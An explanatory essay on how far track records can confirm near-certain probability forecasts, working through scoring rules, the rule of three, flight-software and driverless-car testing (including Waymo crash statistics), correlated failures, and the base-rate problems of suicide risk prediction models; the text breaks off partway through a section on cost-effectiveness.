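# Checking whether near-certain predictions from superhuman forecasters can be trusted

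## Calibration, rare outcomes and what a track record can show

Forecasters are calibrated when events happen about as often as they predict, so that it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. Meteorologists have checked this for decades, and it is fairly easy for them because rain is common and they learn the outcome the next day. It is much harder to check extreme probabilities (roughly those below 1% or above 99%), such as a 0.1% chance that a part fails in flight, because the misses that would expose a bad forecaster are rare. For a superhuman predictor, a system whose forecasts in some domain are more accurate than those of the best people, outcomes may also be the only evidence, because no human can judge the forecast on its merits.

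Suppose such a system reviews a thousand planned operations, gives each a 99.9% chance of being safe, and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is the stated 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures is 37%. That chance is 14% if the true rate is 0.2%, twice the stated rate, and 90% if the true rate is 0.01%. The clean run is therefore more than six times as likely if the system overstates the danger tenfold as it is if the system understates it by half, but it rules out neither. It is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, which would produce such a run about four times in 100,000.

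### Calibration and the ways to score it

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that the event should have happened in a fraction p of the cases with a forecast of p. The usual way to show this is a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

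Computer forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1, so hardly any two are equal, and analysts sort them into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and plot one point per bin. The picture then depends on the bins. For one set of daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different diagrams from nine, ten and eleven bins. Their remedy is an algorithm that assumes the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises, and pools neighbouring forecasts wherever the raw data break that rule. With near-certain forecasts the trouble with bins is cruder: ten equal bins put 91% and 99.9% in the same one. (For quantities such as rainfall, there is also tail calibration, the same kind of check confined to values beyond a high threshold.)

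Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. In each bin, take the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, ignoring its sign, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average forecast in bin b|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N the total. Because ECE counts in percentage points, errors at the extremes barely register. A system that states 99.9% throughout and is right 99% of the time fails ten times as often as it should, and its ECE is 0.9 percentage points, which most people would read as excellent. Any estimate of ECE also carries sampling error, and there are lower bounds on how few outcomes can pin it down.

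Scoring rules penalize each forecast separately, without bins. If x is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the Brier score is (x − y)². The log score is −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if not. Analysts average either score over all the forecasts, and lower is better. Both are strictly proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they believe.

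The Brier and log scores differ most at the extremes. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log penalty has no upper limit. When an event happens, the log penalty is 6.9 if the forecast gave it a probability of 0.1%, 13.8 if it gave one in a million, and infinite if it gave zero. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts it as a drawback that a single case can swing the whole average this way, especially where some recorded outcomes are wrong. This is a real concern for forecasts of 99.9%, because if one outcome in a thousand is mislabelled, labelling errors are as common as the misses an evaluator is trying to count.

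### Calibration is not skill

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) imagines a place where it rains half the time. One forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every night, while another, who has a crystal ball, announces 100% or 0% and is always right. Both are calibrated. If it rains every other day, the first forecaster has missed an obvious pattern. One way to reveal this is to check calibration on the odd days alone, when the forecast averages 50% but it always rains.

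Proper scores show the difference without such investigation. Each is the sum of reliability (the penalty for miscalibration) and uncertainty (how variable the event itself is), minus resolution (how far the outcomes differ between one stated probability and another). In Dawid's rainy town, the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.25. The 50% forecaster has no resolution and so scores 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who says 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest, an example of Lane's, scores 0.16, and the crystal ball scores 0.

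The base rate of an event is how common it is in the population or period considered. If one operation in a thousand fails, a system that gives every operation a 0.1% chance of failure is only restating the base rate. It is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help identify which operation will fail.

### What a wrong number costs

Suppose the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p. The expected Brier score is

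q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (q − p)² + q(1 − q)

The last part is the event's own unpredictability, which no forecaster can avoid, so the expected penalty for stating the wrong number is (q − p)². Under the log score, the same calculation gives an extra penalty of

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* makes the link to the diagram: that 2026 paper defines the reliability term as the average of this kind of penalty, with the frequency that actually goes with each forecast standing in for q.

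Suppose one forecaster states 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, and another states 60% when it is 50%. The Brier penalties for these errors are 0.000081 and 0.01, so the tenfold understatement counts for less than a hundredth as much as the other error. The log penalties are 0.014 and 0.020, which is much closer to how most people would weigh the two errors if the 1% were the chance of a disaster.

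Neither score helps identify overconfidence until a failure has occurred. Until then, the forecaster who states the lowest failure probability scores best under both rules, whether or not that probability is justified. If the true failure rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that the first hundred cases include no failures, and a ranking made at that point would put the most overconfident forecaster first.

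### What a spotless record rules out

If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n cases in a row pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians treat a rate as ruled out at 95% confidence when a record this clean would come up at most 5% of the time under it:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so n has to be about 3/p. Conversely, a record of n cases without a miss puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the miss rate, which is called the rule of three. Ruling out a 1% miss rate takes 299 cases without a miss, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. The thousand clean operations above rule out miss rates over 0.3%, which is three times the rate the system stated.

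Medicine has long relied on this arithmetic. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact version to plan small trials. Up to 31% of patients on a common starting dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose hearing permanently, so seven patients in a row without hearing loss are enough to show, at 90% confidence, that an added treatment brings the rate below 31%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators call for the rule of three when a suspected side effect never appeared in the trials. The paper also notes that the upper limit can make an effect nobody has seen look more frequent than it is.

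Seven patients are enough because 31% is a large number. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how the number of cases needed grows as failures get rarer. The paper is about safety testing of AI models, where evaluators send a model prompts meant to provoke harmful output, but the calculations apply to any series of independent cases.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean record in 520 cases | In 2,100 cases | In 10,000 cases | Clean cases needed to rule the rate out (95%) |
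|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

These numbers assume no failures. A single failure raises the 2,995 cases needed to about 4,700. A clean record of 2,995 shows only that the true failure rate is probably no worse than 0.1%. It cannot show that 0.1% is the right number, because a rate of zero fits the record as well as any other. Showing that 0.1% is right to within about a fifth takes about a hundred failures, and so about 100,000 cases.

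All of this assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harms when it reports none, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. If the checks catch only half of the failures, twice as many clean cases are needed to support the same claim.

### Telling 0.1% from 1%

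In practice, we often need to know which of two claims the record favours. Suppose one forecaster puts the failure rate at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Each safe outcome is slightly more likely under the first claim, by a ratio of 0.999 to 0.99, so it raises the odds of that claim by about 0.9%. Each failure is ten times more likely under the second claim and offsets the evidence from about 250 safe outcomes. Multiplying these ratios over the whole record gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which anyone should multiply their prior odds.

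If the true rate is 0.1%, the logarithm of that factor grows on average by 0.0067 per case. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, with q at 0.1% and p at 1%, because the gap between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Evidence of 20 to 1, enough to turn even odds into a 95% probability, has a logarithm of 3.0, so reaching it takes about 3.0/0.0067, or 450, cases.

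That is an average, and individual runs vary widely. In 64% of runs of 450, no failure occurs and the odds reach 59 to 1. In 29%, one failure occurs and the odds reach only about 6 to 1. In about one run in thirteen, two or more failures occur and the evidence favors the wrong forecaster.

Failure rates that differ tenfold are also relatively easy to tell apart. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Kaur finds that 520 clean cases shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and that a factor of ten takes 4,602. Similar forecasters are hard to tell apart at less extreme probabilities too. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) simulated a forecaster who always gives the favourite an 89% chance, which is also the favourite's true chance of winning. After 28 years of elections, this forecaster almost always has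 a better record than someone guessing by coin flip, but it takes 2,588 years to outperform a rival who says 85% as reliably.

### When outcomes are not independent

An American presidential election is made up of 56 state and district contests, which looks like a way to shorten the wait. It helps less than one would hope, because the contests move together: a polling error in one swing state usually turns up in the next. If a forecaster's accuracy has a correlation of ρ between any two contests in the same year, and σ² is the variance of a single result, then Grimmer and colleagues show that the variance of the measured accuracy after T elections with N contests each is

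σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding contests shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with more elections. Rearranging the formula gives the effective sample size, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent outcomes that would carry the same information as N contests. With a correlation of 0.1, the 56 contests are equivalent to fewer than nine independent outcomes, and a million contests would be equivalent to no more than ten.

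Kaur applies the same correction to AI safety tests, where many prompts are variations on one template. For groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 2,995 clean results provide about as much evidence as 880 independent ones. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the rule of three is only a first approximation, but correlation certainly weakens the evidence, because it makes a clean record more likely for a system with the same failure rate. In the extreme case, if a thousand forecasts all assume that the pump feeding every machine will keep working, they succeed or fail together and count as a single test.

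Estimating a failure rate also requires care in choosing what to count. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn at least one harmful response from its model Claude 2, which is consistent with a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the rate per response can't be calculated from what the company published.

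Future cases must also resemble past ones, which no formula for n can guarantee. Höltgen (2026) proves in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that when a predictor is off by 20 percentage points on average over a whole population, at most about 0.4% of possible samples of 500 would make it look less than 5 points off. Past calibration is therefore good evidence about later cases if they come from the same population. A record built on easy questions sets no limit on the failure rate for hard ones unless something connects the two. Calibration also lets a decision-maker predict total losses only if it holds separately among cases with the same stakes, because a system can look calibrated overall while being too cautious about minor outcomes and too confident about disasters.

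### The single case

In May 2011 Barack Obama described the intelligence that had placed Osama bin Laden in a house in Pakistan as "still a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was there, but that does not show that 55% was the right probability or that 30% would have been wrong. Lane notes that a forecast of a single case can match its outcome perfectly only if it is 0 or 1.

More data of the ordinary sort does not fix this. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns 70% to both an easy case and a hard one. Its guarantee applies to the population, so we can't use it to tell which of the two predictions to trust. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, proved a version of this for forecasts of a quantity. If a test looks at a finite set of outcomes and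 sometimes certifies a forecaster as right about each individual case, then there is a possible world in which the forecaster is badly wrong about individual cases and the test certifies it at least as often. The theorem assumes that no case occurs twice and that the forecaster always gives the same answer to the same case.

For example, in one world every machine might have a 0.1% chance of failing. In another, one machine in a thousand might have a hidden flaw that makes it certain to fail, while the rest are perfectly safe. Running randomly chosen machines once each would produce the same kind of record in both worlds.

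The natural response is to look at similar cases, but someone has to choose what counts as similar. Dawid uses the example of the risk that a man called Sam dies within a year. An insurer can use the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but a different list of traits gives a different rate, and with enough traits the group shrinks to Sam alone. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid thinks there is no objective individual risk to find. An outsider can test a forecaster's numbers against outcomes in many well-chosen groups, and then place limited confidence in the number for Sam. Höltgen is a little more willing to call such numbers Sam's own risk, as long as everyone understands that they depend on the model, but thinks it is unrealistic to expect calibration across a handful of very grave decisions.

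So evaluators check groups, and the choice of group can change the answer completely. The tool for narrowing a group is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B cases in which A also happens. A forecaster is calibrated if the conditional probability of an event, given a forecast of p, is p.

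If 100 out of 100,000 operations fail, the base rate of failure is 0.1%. Say 1,000 of the operations took place in bad weather, and 50 of those failed. People often confuse the probability of failure given bad weather, which is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, with the probability of bad weather given failure, which is 50 in 100, or 50%. If an alarm had gone off for exactly the bad-weather operations, its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, would be 5%. A system that gave all 100,000 operations a 0.1% chance of failure would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set but would understate the risk in bad weather by a factor of fifty, and nobody would find out until they sorted the record by weather.

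## Testing flight software and driverless cars for very rare failures

Aircraft engineers faced the same sample-size problem decades ago. A critical system on a civil airliner is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just meets this requirement still has about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many such systems.

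The requirement as written left out software faults. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but a software fault is a design mistake that is present from the start and has no effect until some input triggers it. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from a limit that everything else had to meet, but it was hard to show that any program met it.

### A billion hours of testing

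A billion hours is about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times as strict as one failure in a billion hours. It allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running ten copies of the system would expect to wait 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. A single failure also gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. By the rule of three, testers need three billion hours without a failure to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

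Butler and Finelli extrapolated from how one program improved as programmers fixed its bugs. Its failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% after the first few fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system, where a 3.6-fold increase in the estimated time between failures took nearly twelve times as much testing. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Any fix can also introduce a new bug, so failure-free hours from before the fix are weaker evidence that the software is reliable afterwards.

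### What failure-free running is worth

Littlewood and Strigini then asked what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a prior (a probability for each possible failure rate) and updates it on the evidence. Suppose the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t₀ hours without failing is e^(−λt₀). If the observer starts out treating every value of λ from zero to infinity as equally likely, the updated distribution is t₀e^(−λt₀), and the chance of a further t hours without failure is

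∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. An observer who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure, and needs a billion failure-free hours to give even odds on another billion.

The prior behind this result is unrealistic, as Littlewood and Strigini admit. It is "improper", because equal weights over an infinite range cannot add up to 1, and it is not really neutral, because it gives the range from 1,000 to 1,001 failures an hour as much weight as the range from zero to one. A prior that treats each tenfold range of failure rates as equally likely, which might seem fairer, gives no usable probability after a test with no failures. The exact figure of one half therefore depends on how we choose to represent ignorance, but conventional confidence limits usually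 agree with the Bayesian answer to within a factor of ten, so the scale of the problem does not depend on that choice.

An observer with real prior knowledge of a system can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that knowledge rather than the test. In one example, a system runs for a thousand hours without failing, and the observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. With the prior used in that example, the observer must already have given the system a 46% chance before the test, so the test added four percentage points.

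The aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical limit on software errors, because no method could give trustworthy numbers at that level, and prescribed good development practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, plant designers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that failure rate with about 30,000 failure-free trials, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing even for its most demanding class of software, though it also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

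### How far a driverless car must drive

Cars are less reliable than airliners, so the numbers are smaller, but they are still daunting. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars are no worse:

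n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers is harder. The last column of the table gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles to show the cars are no worse | Miles to show they are 20% better |
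|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The same hundred cars would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. Bigger improvements would take far less driving to detect. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a better than 80% chance of a statistically significant result after about 580 million miles.

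### What Waymo's record settles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Its successor Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected of average human drivers on the same kinds of streets. Its published figures imply about 183 crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of 82%. They also imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. With only three such crashes, Waymo may have been lucky, but even if the long-run average for that distance is nine, about the upper 95% confidence limit, the reduction would still be around 85%.

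Other studies agree. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group independent of Waymo, reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. I consider it settled that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the cities and conditions in the data. The same is probably settled for serious crashes, as long as deaths and serious injuries are counted together.

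Waymo says that it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, which is only a rough yardstick for city streets, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. That distance is just short of the 275 million miles required even with no deaths. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists a fatal collision involving a driverless car in January 2025, and one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

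Waymo also has little data for individual cities. It reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, so even at the human crash rate there would be a 15% chance of seeing none. The human figures exclude freeways, and the cities get little or no snow. Waymo also pools the miles driven by every version of its software, so the total is evidence about today's version only if the updates did not add faults.

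Minor crashes are common but hard to count consistently. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, while driverless car companies must report far more of theirs. IIHS researchers therefore had to judge which of 736 reported crashes an ordinary driver would have told the police about, and they chose 22% of them. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

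### Speeding up the tests

One way to shorten these tests is to run them faster than real time. Butler and Finelli show that this can work for a system that acts rarely. A flight controller, by contrast, handles at least ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight gives it at least 360,000 chances to fail. If a system handled one input a day and testers could run ten a second, they could expect to check the same requirement in about 16 months. But someone also has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. If a forecaster makes predictions about next year, testers have to wait until then to check them.

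Mechanical engineers can also take a shortcut by overloading a part, because a beam that holds a heavy load will hold a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress.

Simulation lets developers drive many more miles, but the simulated traffic has to produce dangerous situations about as often as real roads do. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, a driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes and estimated one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Crashes that frequent are easy to count, but a safer system would need more runs. Splitting a rare crash into more likely stages would reduce that number, but it would not show that the simulated hazards are realistic. The Autoware software also received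 perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by failing to see something.

Waymo has simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crashes that people have, but records of human crashes leave out mistakes that only software would make.

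### Redundancy and shared failures

Another reply is to build an ultra-reliable system out of moderately reliable parts. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one run in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail on about three runs in a trillion. At one run a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Each version's own failure rate is still high enough to measure. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

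In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions, all written to the same specification, on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

Programmers who don't copy each other can still write versions that fail together more often than if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Let d be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. The chance that two versions both fail is the average of d² over all inputs, which equals the square of d's average plus its variance. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on 7% of those, and no version fails on the rest. The average failure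 rate is 0.07%, as in the experiment, but two versions fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The same would apply to a second opinion from another forecaster that finds the same cases hard.

Even a better experiment can't establish that software versions fail independently when failures are very rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times the rate expected if they failed independently, yet testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence that multiple versions are more reliable than one, but testers have no justification for multiplying the versions' failure rates together.

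### Near misses and minor crashes

Near misses and minor crashes are common enough to count, so they might help predict severe crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles. That is roughly 500 crashes of any kind for each crash with a serious injury or death in Waymo's overall record.

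The prediction works only if the ratio of minor to severe crashes is known, and the ratio for human drivers does not carry over to Waymo. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have one serious crash for every 18 with any injury. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but there were three. Other data also show smaller reductions in milder crashes. IIHS found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes an early study of 7.1 million miles in which those reductions were 55% and 80%.

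One likely reason is that Waymo has a different mix of crashes. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Here the proxy made Waymo look more dangerous than it was. It could just as easily make a car look safer than it is, if the car almost never has minor collisions but occasionally fails to recognize a truck.

### Starting from partial evidence

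Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no evidence about a car except its mileage. But developers carry out design reviews, simulations and supervised driving before they remove the driver. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, someone who co-wrote a reply to Kalra and Paddock suggests asking instead how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

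Conservative Bayesian inference does this without requiring a complete prior. The assessor states one belief, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. To find the confidence that the rate is no higher than a target r after n clean miles, it places the whole of θ at exactly ε, the worst rate the belief allows. It places the remaining probability just above r, where an unacceptable failure rate is hardest to detect. The confidence is then at least

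θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn))

An assessor who starts out 90% sure that a driverless car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate needs 76 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 300 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock required, and one who starts at 10% needs 524 million. The co-author warns that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. Even so, checking a claim under the best possible assumptions can show that it is too optimistic.

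Nearly all of an assessor's confidence in flight software has to come from evidence available before testing. An assessor who is 90% sure that a program is ten times better than the target of one failure in a billion hours still needs 830 million failure-free test hours to be 95% sure that it meets the target. A failure-free test of 100,000 hours would raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.0008%.

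That initial 90% also needs a justification, and the obvious one is the developer's past success. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its earlier projects, an assessor who began with no opinion should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. Eight successes would be enough for 90%. But a project counts as a success only if its program really met its target, and nobody can know that until the program has run for billions of hours in service.

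## Screening for rare conditions

Health systems treat millions of patients, so unlike aircraft engineers, they see even rare outcomes often enough to count them. Researchers have used those counts to test predictors of suicide, sepsis and other rare conditions, and have found that a predictor can be right about nearly everyone even when most of its alarms are false.

### Why most alarms are false

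Two numbers describe how a screening test behaves. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags anyway. Suppose the base rate is π, the sensitivity is s and the false-positive rate is f. Then a fraction πs of everyone tested has the condition and sets off an alarm, while a fraction (1 − π)f sets one off without having it. The positive predictive value, or share of alarms that are correct, is

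PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Bayes's rule gives the probability that a person flagged by a test has the condition. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a condition, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Of 100,000 people, 100 have the condition, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 people. Only 99 of the 1,098 people it flags, or about 9%, have the condition.

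People who expect 99% here are making a mistake called base-rate neglect: they judge the alarm by the quality of the test and forget how few people had the condition to begin with. The alarm is still strong evidence, as another form of Bayes's rule makes clear:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × s/f

The positive likelihood ratio, s/f, is 99 in this example, so an alarm raises the odds of having the condition from 1:999 to about 1:10. The ratio would have to be 999 for half the alarms to be correct, which at the same sensitivity means a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

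The all-clears are far more reliable than the positive results. Of the 98,902 people the test clears, only one has the condition, so a cleared person has a 99.999% probability of being healthy. That probability was already 99.9% before the test, so the all-clear raises it by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Predicting suicide

Psychiatrists have known about this problem for decades. In a study published in 1983, Alex Pokorny assessed patients' suicide risk and then followed them. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false alarms and that more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group.

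Newer models draw on the medical records of millions of people. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed 17 cohort studies covering 64 models and more than 14 million people in five countries. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but in most of them no more than 1% of the patients flagged as at risk of suicide later died by suicide. Belsher and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

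Suicide attempts are much more common than suicide deaths, so alarms about attempts are correct more often. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon et al., 2018) looked at the 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores. Within 90 days, 5.4% of those patients had attempted suicide and 0.26% had died by suicide.

The most recent large review of machine-learning models, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), pools 53 studies. The reviewers judged only three of them to be at low risk of bias. Positive likelihood ratios averaged between 6.5 and 9.9, depending on the outcome and the study design. The table shows how often alarms would be correct in different populations at a ratio of 10 and at a ratio of 50, which is far better than those averages.

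| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Correct alarms, ratio of 10 | Correct alarms, ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% | 50.5% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41.0% | 77.7% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 65.6% | 90.5% |

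A high positive predictive value may therefore reflect the choice of patients more than the quality of the model. *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients* (Peña-Gómez, Fradera et al., 2026) reports that just over half of the alarms from its best models were correct. But the patients were all in mental health care at one Catalan hospital, and 8.5% of them had attempted or died by suicide. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, only 1% to 1.5% of alarms would be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

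The time window matters for the same reason. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025), a neural network flagged the 5% of discharged patients it rated at highest risk. Of those, 0.19% died by suicide within a week and 1.6% within 180 days. Doctors most need warnings about the first days after discharge, but a smaller share of alarms is correct over that shorter period.

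The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) has used a suicide model in its clinics since 2017. Every month the model scores all of the VA's patients, and staff contact the clinicians of the top 0.1%. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, the model flagged 6,276 of 6.3 million patients, and 3.4 of those flagged (0.054%) died by suicide in the next 30 days. Only about 180 patients died by suicide each month, so even if a list of that length had included all of them, the rate would have been about 2.8%.

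About 98% of the deaths were among patients the model had not flagged, even though those patients had a 99.997% chance of not dying by suicide that month.

### When a few correct alarms are enough

A model with a low positive predictive value can still be useful if the response to its alarms is cheap or effective enough. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) simulated two responses. One was a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, which costs $96 a year and cuts suicide attempts by 17%. The other was cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs $1,088 and cuts them by 53%. They counted a response as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained.

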